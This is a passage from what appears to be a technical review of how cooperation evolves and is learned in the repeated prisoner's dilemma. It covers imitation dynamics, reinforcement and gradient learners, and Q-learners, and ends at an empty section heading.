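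A simple imitation rule shows how this can happen. A randomly chosen player compares payoffs with another randomly chosen player and copies that player's strategy with the same switching probability as in introspection dynamics, except that the gain is now how much more the other player earns. The fixation probability of a mutant is then

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β(g₁ + … + gₖ))),

where gᵢ is the mutant strategy's payoff advantage when i players use it, and the sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1. For b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9, β = 1 and N = 100, the formula gives these probabilities.

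| Everyone uses | Mutant | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | ALLC | 0.010 |
| ALLC | TFT | 0.010 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 0.643 |
| ALLD | TFT | 0.047 |

The other two moves, from TFT directly to ALLD and from ALLD to ALLC, practically never happen. An ALLC mutant takes over a TFT population only by drift, which succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A TFT mutant among defectors at first earns only about 0.1 less than they do, and TFT becomes the better strategy as soon as seven players use it. The population therefore leaves ALLD, the strict equilibrium, more than four times as easily as it leaves TFT. If all mutations are equally common, it spends 82% of its time at TFT, 1% at ALLC and 17% at ALLD.

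Population size and payoff sensitivity both change this result.

| Players | β | TFT | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| 100 | 1 | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 35% | under 1% | 65% |

The probability that a population drifts from TFT to ALLC falls as the population grows, but only in proportion to 1/N. Escape from ALLD eventually becomes far less likely, because TFT earns more than ALLD only once 57 of 1,000 players, or 557 of 10,000, use it, and the probability of reaching that number by luck falls exponentially with population size. Strictness therefore determines the outcome in very large populations, but not necessarily in a group of 100.

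*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* also finds that intermediate population sizes favor TFT mutants among defectors. In very small populations, a player who helps a competitor falls behind, while in very large ones, selection against the first few TFT players is too strong. With the payoffs above and β = 1, a TFT mutant does better than a neutral one in populations of three to almost 1,000.

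Greater sensitivity has a similar effect. At β = 0, players use each of the three strategies a third of the time. Some sensitivity helps TFT, because players abandon ALLC quickly once defectors appear and adopt TFT more reliably once it earns more. At β = 10, however, players rarely copy the first few TFT players in an ALLD population, who earn slightly less than the defectors. Drift between TFT and ALLC continues at the same rate, because the two strategies earn the same payoff.

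A population can spend most of its time at TFT even when mutual TFT is not an equilibrium. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) notes that keeping track of the other player's moves may lower the payoff of TFT players, while ALLC players don't need to do this. Suppose the reduction is 0.01 per round. ALLC is then the better reply to TFT, and the fixation probability of an ALLC mutant rises from 0.010 to 0.016. In a population of 100 with β = 1, TFT's share of the time falls to 72%, still well above the 26% for ALLD. So a population does not always spend more time at an outcome that satisfies a stronger equilibrium concept than at one that fails it. The concept establishes whether some deviation leaves a player's payoff unchanged or raises it, while the long-run share also depends on how often the population leaves through that deviation, what it moves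 to next and how easily it returns.

The calculations so far assume that mutations are very rare. A neutral mutant that eventually takes over a population of N players needs on the order of N² revisions to do so, so even a modest mutation rate introduces new mutants before the takeover is complete. This can help cooperation in a large population. Suppose revising players sometimes pick one of the three strategies at random instead of imitating. In a very large ALLD population with β = 1 and no cost of using TFT, TFT mutants appear faster than selection can remove them if more than about 0.2% of revisions are random. TFT then passes its tipping point without relying on chance. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise finds that mutation can end the dominance of ALLD in an infinitely large population and produce lasting cycles with substantial cooperation.

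More mutation need not favour cooperation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, let the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy evolve as genes. Their populations moved towards cooperation or defection depending on the mutation rate, memory and how quickly new players replaced old ones.

### Rare errors and the choice between WSLS and ALLD

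Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) later added WSLS and rare execution errors in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, which considers an infinitely repeated game. They let mutations become rare before letting the population grow. In that limit, the result depends heavily on which strategies are available.

| Available strategies | Long-run outcome in large populations |
|---|---|
| ALLD, TFT | TFT |
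| ALLC, ALLD, TFT | ALLD |
| ALLC, ALLD, WSLS | WSLS if b/c is above 3 and selection is weak enough, ALLD if b/c is below 3 |
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT, WSLS | WSLS if b/c is above 2, ALLD if it is below 2 |

Adding ALLC turns a population of TFT players into one of defectors. Errors make the problem worse than neutral drift does, because after a mistake two TFT players retaliate against each other for many rounds and average only (b − c)/2. An ALLC player earns nearly b − c against TFT, so selection favours ALLC over TFT. The population then moves to ALLD, and a large population almost never leaves it.

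WSLS avoids both problems. Two WSLS players resume cooperation soon after a slip, and a WSLS player who defects by mistake against ALLC keeps defecting because defection earns T, so ALLC cannot drift in. WSLS is weak against ALLD because it cooperates every second round. With rare errors, the WSLS player earns −c/2 and the ALLD player earns b/2. Counting only switches between these two strategies, the deviation loss is b/2 − c when both players use WSLS and c/2 when both use ALLD.

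These losses explain the thresholds. WSLS is an equilibrium against ALLD when b exceeds 2c, and its deviation loss is larger than ALLD's when b exceeds 3c. If a population can leave ALLD only through WSLS, the second condition determines the outcome under weak selection. Under strong selection, the threshold rises to about 3.6c because the chance of being copied in this model depends on payoff ratios. When TFT is also available, a population can leave ALLD much more easily, since TFT loses almost nothing against defectors. WSLS then only has to resist ALLD once it is established, so it is enough for b to exceed 2c.

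TFT therefore helps a population reach cooperation, but the population does not settle on TFT. Imhof and colleagues also calculated shares for 10,000 players with c = 1 and weak selection, first for the four strategies and then with a form of GTFT that forgives a tenth of defections.

| b | ALLD | WSLS | ALLD, with GTFT added | WSLS, with GTFT added | GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 1% | 36% | under 1% | 63% |
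| 2.0 | 92% | 6% | 30% | 2% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 97% | 3% | 94% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At b = 2.5, a player loses 0.25 by switching from mutual WSLS to ALLD, and 0.5 by switching from mutual ALLD to WSLS. Comparing only these two strategies would favour ALLD, but players spend nearly all their time at WSLS because they can leave ALLD through TFT. GTFT matters mainly where WSLS is too easy to exploit. GTFT also becomes vulnerable if it forgives too much. At b = 2, its share falls from 67% to 49% if it forgives a third of defections, and to 6% if it forgives half. When it forgives half, a defector earns as much against GTFT as another GTFT player does.

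*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) tests whole families of strategies with the rare-mutation method. A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last action, so TFT and GTFT are reactive but WSLS is not. In one example with 100 players, a TFT mutant takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, slightly more than a neutral mutant would. ALLC then replaces TFT, and ALLD replaces ALLC. When cooperating reduces a player's own payoff only a little, allowing random responses helps reactive players cooperate because it makes GTFT possible, but it doesn't help memory-one players, who can already use WSLS. When cooperating reduces the payoff a lot, some randomness can help memory-one players too.

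Sun and colleagues find that errors can eliminate the benefit of repetition for simple strategies. They calculate how large b/c must be for players on a network to cooperate more than half the time, when payoffs only slightly affect whom they imitate. On a network where this threshold is 10 in the one-shot game, infinite repetition without errors lowers it to 3.4 if players use deterministic reactive strategies, and to 1.9 if they use deterministic memory-one strategies. Any positive error rate returns the threshold for reactive strategies to 10. Memory-one strategies still help cooperation when errors are rare but hinder it when errors are frequent. Longer memories lower the threshold further, provided the game is likely to last long enough for players to use them.

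Whether players act simultaneously or take turns can determine which strategy sustains cooperation. Two WSLS players correct each other's mistakes less easily when they take turns. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, the cooperative strategies that evolve resemble WSLS when players act simultaneously, and GTFT or a related strategy when they alternate. The simultaneous game leads to more cooperation. Further simulations give similar results when games last at least ten rounds, but cooperation rarely evolves in shorter games.

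*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies 26 deterministic strategies in an infinitely large population, where strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. ALLD and GRIM are the only strict equilibria. Of the runs from many different starting points, 5% end at ALLD, 18% at GRIM, and 77% in a mixture in which 83% of players use Forgiver, a strategy that answers a defection with one defection and then offers cooperation again. Because the model has no continuing noise, these percentages are shares of starting points, not long-run shares of time. Strict equilibria can therefore have small basins of attraction even when selection is deterministic.

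The choice of strategies is thus one of the most important assumptions in these models. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes that researchers use unbiased sets of strategies with comparable computational demands, so that a model does not favour cooperation or defection merely because some strategies were left out.

### Learners who adjust their generosity

*Game Dynamics and Equilibrium Computation in the Population Protocol Model* (Alistarh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact long-run distribution over many strategies for players who adjust their strategy gradually. Fixed shares of the population always cooperate (ALLC) or always defect (ALLD). The rest play generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and choose among k equally spaced levels of generosity, from zero to a chosen maximum. Generosity is the probability of cooperating regardless of what the other player just did.

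Players meet in random pairs, and only the first player in each pair can learn from the encounter. If this player uses GTFT, they become one level more generous after meeting an ALLC or GTFT player and one level less generous after meeting an ALLD player. A player who cannot move further along the scale stays at the same level.

Let x be the share of ALLD players. A GTFT player tries to move up a level with probability 1 − x and down with probability x. For moves between neighbouring levels to balance, the player must spend λ = (1 − x)/x times as long at each level as at the one below it, so the levels have weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. In the long run, different players' levels are independent, which gives the exact distribution for the whole population.

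With five generosity levels and 20% of players using ALLD, λ is 4 and the levels have weights 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, from lowest to highest. A GTFT player spends 75% of the time at the highest level and 0.3% at the lowest, and average generosity is 92% of the maximum. When 50% of players use ALLD, all levels are equally likely, and at 80% average generosity falls to 8% of the maximum.

Payoffs do not appear in this distribution because players react to the type of opponent they meet. However, Alistarh and colleagues show that the adjustments are consistent with payoff incentives if δ exceeds c/b, GTFT players do not always cooperate in the first round, and the maximum generosity is below 1 − c/(δb), which is 0.63 for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Under these conditions, greater generosity raises a player's payoff against other GTFT players, lowers it against defectors, and does not lower it against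 ALLC.

Adding generosity levels is like reducing the step size, because each encounter then changes a player's generosity by less. The average long-run distribution can come closer to an equilibrium, but learning takes longer. Alistarh and colleagues prove that the most a GTFT player could gain by choosing a different level shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of levels, if ALLD players make up at most a third of the population and the payoffs, δ and maximum generosity meet further conditions. When the share of ALLD players is not close to a half, the number of encounters needed to approach the long-run distribution grows at most in proportion to k × n × log n, where n is the population size. If the share is exactly a half, k² replaces k in this bound.

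This is much faster than the exponential waiting times for a large population to move between equilibria, but the learners here have an easier task because no ALLD player changes strategy and no GTFT player can become an unconditional defector. The distribution describes how forgiving reciprocators become among a fixed number of defectors, whereas in the imitation models learning determines the number of defectors.

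## Learning speed, memory and unequal learners

A learner with a small step size or a long memory can take thousands of games to react to a change in the other player's behaviour, even if it is very sensitive to payoffs. Learning speed affects how long learners stay at an equilibrium. It can also affect which equilibrium they reach, particularly when some players learn faster than others.

### Small steps and rare escapes

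Williams (2018), in *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*, studies two players who give recent observations more weight than old ones. Suppose they play the repeated game many times, choosing TFT or ALLD each time, and let x be a player's estimate of the probability that the other will use TFT. After each game, the player changes the estimate to

x + α × (observation − x),

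where the observation is 1 if the other player used TFT and 0 otherwise. With a step size α of 0.1, the last ten games have 65% of the total weight in the estimate. With α = 0.01, they have less than 10%.

Random shocks then change the expected payoffs of both strategies, and each player chooses the strategy with the higher resulting payoff. One type of shock produces the logit rule. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.6, a player with estimate x therefore uses TFT with the same probability as a revising player in the earlier large-population example when a share x of the group uses TFT.

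When the step size α is small, individual shocks largely cancel out, and the estimates stay close to a smooth average path. They rise when players use TFT more often than expected and fall when they use it less often. If β = 10 and both players have the same estimate, it falls to about 0.02 if it starts below 0.235 and rises to almost 1 if it starts above 0.235. The step size doesn't change where the estimate ends up, but reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 means it takes about ten times as many games to get there.

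The players can still cross the threshold by chance. If α = 0.1, both estimates rise from 0.024 to above 0.235 after three games in a row in which both players happen to use TFT. With α = 0.01, this takes 25 such games in a row. A longer run in which they don't both use TFT every time can also be enough, but the number of unusual choices needed is always roughly proportional to 1/α.

Williams uses large-deviation theory, the mathematics of such rare events, to find the most likely escape route. Suppose a player's estimate implies using TFT with probability G, but over many games the player uses it with frequency f. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of games, at a rate per game of

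f log(f/G) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − G)).

This rate is the relative entropy of f with respect to G. It is zero when f equals G, so it is zero along the average path. V is the lowest total of both players' rates along any escape route, and it does not depend on α. The expected time to escape grows roughly like exp(V/α).

In Williams' main example, two players earn 3 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the A player gets 2 and the B player gets nothing. A is risk-dominant because a player who deviates alone loses 3 at A but only 2 at B. With normally distributed payoff shocks of standard deviation 1, the escape cost V is 3.71 from A and 0.28 from B. At α = 0.1, exp(V/α) is about 16 for leaving B and 10¹⁶ for leaving A. Williams simulated 1,000 runs with these settings, starting where the two equilibria attract learners equally. After 100 rounds the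 runs were split almost evenly between A and B, but after 5,000 rounds nearly all were at A. At α = 0.01, exp(V/α) is about 10¹² for leaving B, so an observer would be unlikely to see the same shift.

Williams proves that in symmetric two-by-two games with two stable equilibria, learners spend almost all their time at the risk-dominant one as the step size goes to zero. In the game between TFT and ALLD, they therefore cooperate almost all the time whenever δ is above 2c/(b + c), as long as the payoff shocks are small enough for both equilibria to be stable. The size of the shocks stays fixed in this limit, whereas earlier results on stochastic stability let the noise vanish. The step size must also stay constant during a run. In ordinary fictitious play it shrinks as observations accumulate, so learners eventually stop escaping from equilibria, and the outcome depends on the starting point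 and early random events.

With three actions, Williams' result can differ from Young's. In a game from Young's 1993 paper, two players each earn 6 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 8 if both choose C. If their choices differ, a player who chose A earns nothing, a player who chose B earns 5, and a player who chose C earns 5 against B and nothing against A. Young's method selects B, while Williams' numerical results select C.

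Mistaken choices of A explain the difference. A player at the C equilibrium switches to B if three eighths of the other player's recent choices were A, or if three fifths were B. A player at the B equilibrium switches to C if two fifths were C. If all mistakes are equally likely, C is slightly easier to leave than B, because three eighths is less than two fifths. But when mistakes come from payoff shocks, players at the C equilibrium hardly ever choose A, because A would lose them 8 and B only 3.

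Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, combine this kind of fading memory with small samples. Their players draw a fixed number of past games, with recent ones more likely, and usually choose a best reply to this sample. This process has a unique long-run distribution. As mistakes become rare, the distribution concentrates on minimal sets of strategies that contain every best reply to any mixture of the strategies in them. Mutual ALLD is such a set whether or not players can also use ALLC, but mutual TFT is one only if they cannot, as with closure under better replies.

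### Forgetting and the survival of cooperation

Cooperation can survive when players choose among ALLC, ALLD and TFT, if they forget and their choices remain noisy. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) studies two players in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, in which using TFT costs 0.08 per round. Each player keeps a score for every strategy. After each game, the player reduces every score by a fraction λ, the rate of memory loss, and adds what that strategy would have earned against the other player's choice. The player then chooses each strategy with probability proportional to exp(β × score).

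If λ is zero, even a small payoff advantage adds up without limit. Galla found that players who observe enough games between updates then end up at ALLD, the only strict equilibrium. With memory loss, a strategy that keeps earning a payoff u has a score that levels off at u/λ. At a resting point, players therefore choose each strategy with probability proportional to

exp((β/λ) × payoff).

Players become more sensitive to lasting payoff differences when they forget more slowly. If β and λ both fall by the same factor, learning follows the same average path, only more slowly.

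Cooperation does best with a moderate rate of memory loss. In Galla's main simulations, β is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so β/λ is 10. At the resting point calculated for this ratio, players use TFT 52% of the time, ALLC 31% and ALLD 16%. They can't settle near mutual ALLD, because TFT earns only 0.17 less than ALLD against a defector. A resting point near mutual ALLD appears only when β/λ exceeds about 29. Too much forgetting makes choices almost random. At β/λ = 1, players use ALLD 38% of the time, TFT 34% and ALLC 27%.

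Galla found that the average path can end in a cycle in the range between the one where ALLD is the only stable outcome and the one where learning settles near the mixture of TFT and ALLC. ALLD is still stable in this intermediate range, so the starting point determines whether the players reach ALLD or the cycle.

These results assume that players see many of each other's choices before they update. With smaller samples, they estimate the other player's strategy inaccurately, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. A learner pushed slightly away from the mixed resting point spirals back, using too much of one strategy and then too much of another. Sampling errors keep pushing the players away before they settle, so the cycles never die out. Increasing the number of observed games from 10 to 1,000 makes the cycles about a tenth as large.

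Averaging over many runs hides these cycles because the runs are at different stages at any given time. Galla's average over 100 runs with samples of ten follows the smooth path closely, even though each run keeps cycling. In the long-run distributions Galla plots for this range of settings, the time average lies near TFT and the players seldom defect unconditionally. The pattern resembles the cycles among imitators, but it needs only two players and no mutants.

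### Testing each action a few times

Small samples can produce cooperation even when players cannot respond to each other's past actions. In Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, members of a large population meet new opponents each time. A player who is revising their action tries cooperation and defection k times each, then adopts the one with the higher average payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A defector gets 1 + g against a cooperator, who gets −l.

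Let p be the share of the population that cooperates. If k = 1, cooperation looks better only when the player meets a cooperator while testing cooperation and a defector while testing defection. This has probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so cooperation dies out.

With two tests of each action, and g and l both below 1, cooperation looks better whenever it happens to meet more cooperators. The probability of this is

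2p(1 − p)³ + p²(1 − p²).

When cooperators are rare, this probability is nearly 2p, so cooperation spreads until it reaches about 28%, where the probability equals p. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that for any larger k there is also a globally stable level of cooperation, between 28% and 50%, if g and l are both below 1/(k − 1).

These players cooperate because they mistake the luck of meeting cooperators for a benefit of cooperating. Running more tests of each action corrects the mistake. In the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c), so the condition simplifies to k < b/c. With b = 3 and c = 1, two tests of each action sustain 28% cooperation, but a population of defectors is stable with four or more tests. As k grows without limit, everyone defects.

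Arigapudi and colleagues compare their range with an average cooperation rate of 37% in 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot game. This comparison supports the model only weakly, because the median values of g and l in those sessions were both 1, and when players test each action twice, the model predicts no cooperation for l above 1.

### Aspirations and locking into cooperation

*Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Macy and Flache, 2002) models learners who need even less information. They see only their own payoffs and compare them with an aspiration level, the payoff they consider satisfactory. A payoff above this level makes a player more likely to repeat the action just taken, and a payoff below it makes the player less likely to do so. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicates the model and studies how its behavior depends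 on step size.

In this example, the one-round payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both players have an aspiration level of 2. The variable s = (payoff − 2)/2 lies between −1 and 1. After each round, a player's probability of repeating the action just taken moves a fraction α|s| of the way to 1 if s is positive, or to 0 if s is negative.

Both players become more likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation, which satisfies them, and after mutual defection, which disappoints them. If only one defects, the defector is satisfied and the cooperator disappointed, so both become more likely to defect. These effects balance on average when each player cooperates 37% of the time, and the average path leads there from any mixed starting point.

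The players can still end up cooperating permanently, because each round of mutual cooperation makes the next one more likely. With α = 0.5, such a round cuts each player's probability of defecting by a quarter. If both players start with a 90% probability of cooperating, the probability that neither ever defects is about 44%. With α = 1/16, each round cuts the probability of defecting by only about 3%, and the probability that neither ever defects is 0.14%.

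The difference is far larger when players start from the balance point of 37%. The probability of going straight into endless cooperation is then about 0.15% with α = 0.5, but less than one in 10²¹ with α = 1/16. In simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, players with α = 0.5 were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds, while those with α = 1/16 still had a probability of cooperating close to 37% after more than two million rounds.

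Yet a theorem in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007) implies that both pairs eventually cooperate forever with probability one, because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. For the slow learners, the theorem is little help in predicting behavior over any period that someone could observe. The average path leads away from full cooperation, so it doesn't predict the eventual outcome.

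The lock-in also depends on players never making mistakes. When two players with α = 0.5 nearly always cooperate, a single mistake by one of them reduces both players' probability of cooperating to about one half. If each player sometimes makes mistakes, the process has a unique long-run distribution, and players keep leaving cooperation and returning to it. In simulations with one mistake per thousand choices, players with α = 0.5 usually returned to cooperation quickly, while those with α = 0.25 spent much longer near the balance point first.

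A lower aspiration level can make cooperation less durable. Players who are satisfied with a payoff of 0.5 are also satisfied with mutual defection. When they start with a 90% probability of cooperating and α = 0.5, about 70% of runs without slips lock into cooperation and 30% into defection. With occasional slips, only defection appears to be stochastically stable in the simulations. One accidental defection is enough to disturb mutual cooperation, but both players have to slip at once to disturb mutual defection, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing while the defector is rewarded.

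Flache and Macy (2002) found that players can also lock into cooperation by chance under the Roth–Erev learning model, so the effect is not specific to one learning rule.

### Fast and slow learners in one population

In each example so far, all players have learned at the same speed. Differences in speed can determine the outcome for gradient learners, who repeatedly adjust their strategy slightly in the direction that raises their payoff fastest. *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) shows that gradient learning and related rules can lead to a wide range of payoffs in repeated games with limited recall, so gradient learning alone does not determine the outcome.

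In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulate 2,500 gradient learners in an infinitely repeated donation game with b = 1 and c = 1/2. A strategy consists of the probability p of cooperating after the other player cooperated, which they call reciprocity, and the probability q of cooperating after the other player defected, which they call forgiveness. Both probabilities must lie between 0.001 and 0.999, which acts like a small error rate and ensures that the opening moves don't affect long-run payoffs.

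The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player responds to the other's last action. It is about 1 for TFT and 0 for both ALLC and ALLD. If player 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds, player 2 cooperates in a share q₂ + r₂x₁. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Player 1 gains by cooperating more when r₂ is above c/b, which is 1/2 here, and by cooperating less when r₂ is below it. GTFT has r equal to c/b, apart from the small limits on p and q, so a player facing it earns the same whatever they do.

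Wolfe and Plotkin start every player with randomly drawn values of p and q. In each step, all players meet one another and then adjust their strategies simultaneously. In one simulation, everyone has a learning rate η of 0.2, and the population ends up at ALLD. In the other, the learning rates are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39 and still average 0.2, but the population approaches GTFT.

Both populations become less cooperative at first. Only about one player in eight starts with r above 1/2, so players do better against the population as a whole by cooperating less. They lower both p and q until nobody forgives more than the minimum. In the population with equal learning rates, all players lose much of their reciprocity during this decline.

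When learning rates vary, the slowest learners hardly change their strategies during this first phase. By the time they have lowered q substantially, most of the faster learners are defecting. A player who meets only defectors has a strong incentive to lower q but little incentive to change p, because their opponents rarely cooperate. Against a population of only ALLD players, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners who started with a high p can therefore keep most of it.

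Once forgiveness has collapsed, the population with varied learning rates has more ALLD players and a lower average p than the population with equal rates. But it also has some players with a higher p than anyone in the other population. The payoff effect of changing p or q is proportional to 1/(1 − r₁r₂)², which is about 28 for two players with r = 0.9 but only 1.8 for two with r = 0.5. These few reciprocators therefore give one another a strong incentive to cooperate more. As their r rises, cooperating also begins to raise the others' payoffs, and p and then q increase throughout the population.

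Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had learned at varied speeds still reached GTFT when they gave everyone the same low rate, and the one that had learned at equal speeds still reached ALLD when they gave its members different rates. Variation therefore matters early, when it can still preserve reciprocity.

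Wolfe and Plotkin prove parts of this process. Once everyone is at minimum forgiveness, one condition on the distribution of p guarantees that the population reaches ALLD. The population with equal rates meets this condition by step 1,900, so it is then certain to reach ALLD. Another condition guarantees TFT, but only if forgiveness is held at its minimum, and the population with varied rates leaves that minimum before meeting the condition. They also prove that, when everyone has the maximum p, GTFT is the only population in which no player gains by changing q.

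The approach to GTFT is a simulation result. All players had maximum p for the first time at step 5,800, when q averaged 0.41, compared with 0.499 at GTFT. At step 25,000, one player was still exploiting the others' forgiveness with a p of 0.68. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a weighted sample of 125 players for ten billion steps, at a hundred times the original learning rates. The sample moved closer to GTFT but did not reach it exactly.

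Even after a population has reached GTFT, small disturbances can drive it away. If everyone has the same learning rate and becomes slightly more forgiving by the same amount, r falls below c/b, and Wolfe and Plotkin prove that the population never returns at the learning rate they use. They also simulated disturbing random fractions of a population of 250 in many different ways. All players returned to maximum reciprocity in 500 simulations with varied learning rates, but none did in 500 with equal rates. Slow learners again preserved enough reciprocity for the others to recover.

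More variation in learning rates allows cooperation at lower values of b/c, but at some values no amount of variation in the tested range is enough. In populations of 10, the random starting strategies often determine the outcome, while in populations of 1,000 nearly all runs with the same settings end the same way.

Random changes in strategy, like variation in learning speed, can preserve cooperation. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to the strategies of players with equal learning rates, the population also approached something close to GTFT, but two such players learning only from each other still ended up defecting. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) also links random fluctuations to cooperation among Q-learners.

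In the main simulations, however, only the initial draw of strategies and learning rates is random. Wolfe and Plotkin call a mix of strategies in the population a "stationary distribution" if learning no longer changes it. GTFT and ALLD are both stationary in this sense, and players do not move between them without a disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin's result therefore shows which outcome a population approaches from a given start, not what share of time it spends at each.

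### Whether selfish learning survives

All these learners try only to raise their own payoffs. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) ask whether such players would do better with a different learning rule. A selfish learner in their model occasionally considers a slightly different memory-one strategy and adopts it if it would earn more against the other player's current strategy. Of 100,000 simulated pairs with b = 2 and c = 1, about 6% ended in mutual cooperation and the overwhelming majority in mutual defection.

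A player using the alternative rule usually accepts changes that increase the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are nearly equal, and changes that reduce the gap when they are far apart. If just one player learns this way and the other learns selfishly, most pairs end up cooperating, even when both start at ALLD. Payoffs are equal at that start, so the player using the alternative rule experiments with cooperation to raise the total. Because this player also values fairness, they then make their cooperation conditional on the other's, until cooperating becomes the selfish learner's best reply.

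Both aims are necessary, because a player who cares only about the total payoff ends up cooperating unconditionally with a defector, and one who cares only about equality often settles for equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete, with the more successful one becoming more common. The result depends on how long players learn before their payoffs count. Selfish learning takes over when players have fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise a strategy, because those using the fairer rule sacrifice payoffs early on. The fairer rule takes over when they have more than about 60, even if its initial share is small. In between, whichever rule is sufficiently common at the start takes over.

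Selfish learning can survive in games where two selfish learners already reach an efficient outcome. In some snowdrift games, for example, one ends up always cooperating and the other always defecting. They share the payoff unequally, but their combined payoff is as high as possible, so a fairer learning rule has no advantage on average.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, selfish learning is therefore unstable when players have enough time to learn. But McAvoy and colleagues' evolutionary model doesn't show that the fairer rule would last, because it contains only these two rules, and a third might exploit players willing to give up payoffs to reach cooperation. The fairer rule also requires players to know how a change of strategy would affect the other player's payoff, whereas selfish learners need to know only how it would affect their own.

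## Q-learners that never stop exploring

Most of the learners described so far choose among complete strategies, such as TFT and ALLD. A Q-learner estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, so it can arrive at a strategy such as WSLS that nobody listed in advance. Economists also use Q-learners to study whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together, and they disagree about whether the cooperation seen in simulations would last.

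### The value table

A Q-learner with one round of memory has eight estimates, one for each action in each of four situations, the possible outcomes of the previous round. Suppose it takes action a in situation s, earns a payoff r and arrives in situation s′. It then replaces the estimate Q(s, a) with

(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [(1 − δ) × r + δ × (the higher estimate in s′)].

The other seven estimates stay the same. Because of the second term in the square brackets, an action with a low immediate payoff can still get a high estimate if it leads to a good situation. When the learner explores, it picks C or D at random, so overall it takes the lower-rated action with probability ε/2.

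Suppose the payoffs are T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, δ is 0.65, and two WSLS players rarely explore. After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 0.80. Defecting is worth 0.71, because it earns 1 now but leads to a round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. If the other player happens to defect, the cooperator earns nothing that round, and with α = 0.1 its estimate for cooperating falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If the other player also defects the next two times this situation arises, the estimate falls to 0.68 and the player starts to defect after mutual cooperation. With α = 0.01, this change would take 23 such defections in a row.

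Many studies of pricing programs reduce the exploration rate ε over time, so that the learners eventually settle on fixed strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer keep both ε and the learning rate α constant, because a program that stops exploring can't adapt when market conditions change. Their learners keep moving among the 256 possible pairs of strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure cooperation by the share of time spent at cooperative pairs.

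### Which equilibria Q-learners can reach

Because these Q-learners keep exploring, all four situations occur, so an equilibrium strategy must prescribe the better action in each. This requirement rules out TFT, as subgame perfection does. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best reply to a TFT player in the donation game is ALLC if δ is above c/b and ALLD if it is below. The remaining strategies are ALLD, GRIM and WSLS. When exploration is rare, WSLS requires δ to be above c/(b − c), a higher threshold than GRIM's c/b.

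Other studies show that learning can lead to WSLS. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) has the players take turns learning, each against a fixed strategy until its estimates converge. WSLS is an equilibrium of this process if δ is large enough. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves convergence to WSLS for Q-learners trained by self-play, and reports similar behaviour in deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network.

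With longer memories, Q-learners can sustain many more outcomes. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) studies learners whose step size shrinks as they gain experience. Its result concerns subgame-perfect equilibria that are strict after every history the players can remember. The probability that the learners keep playing such an equilibrium forever can be made as close to one as desired, by starting their estimates close enough to those of the equilibrium and making the steps small enough. If the players are patient and have enough memory, these equilibria can give them close to nearly any combination of payoffs covered by the folk theorem.

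Learning therefore shares the folk theorem's problem of multiple equilibria, because the starting point determines which equilibrium the players keep. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues do not establish how large the region of starting points that lead to each equilibrium is. With a constant step size and constant exploration, the learners eventually leave any equilibrium, so the share of time they spend in each one depends on how hard it is to leave.

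### A boundary between defection and cooperation

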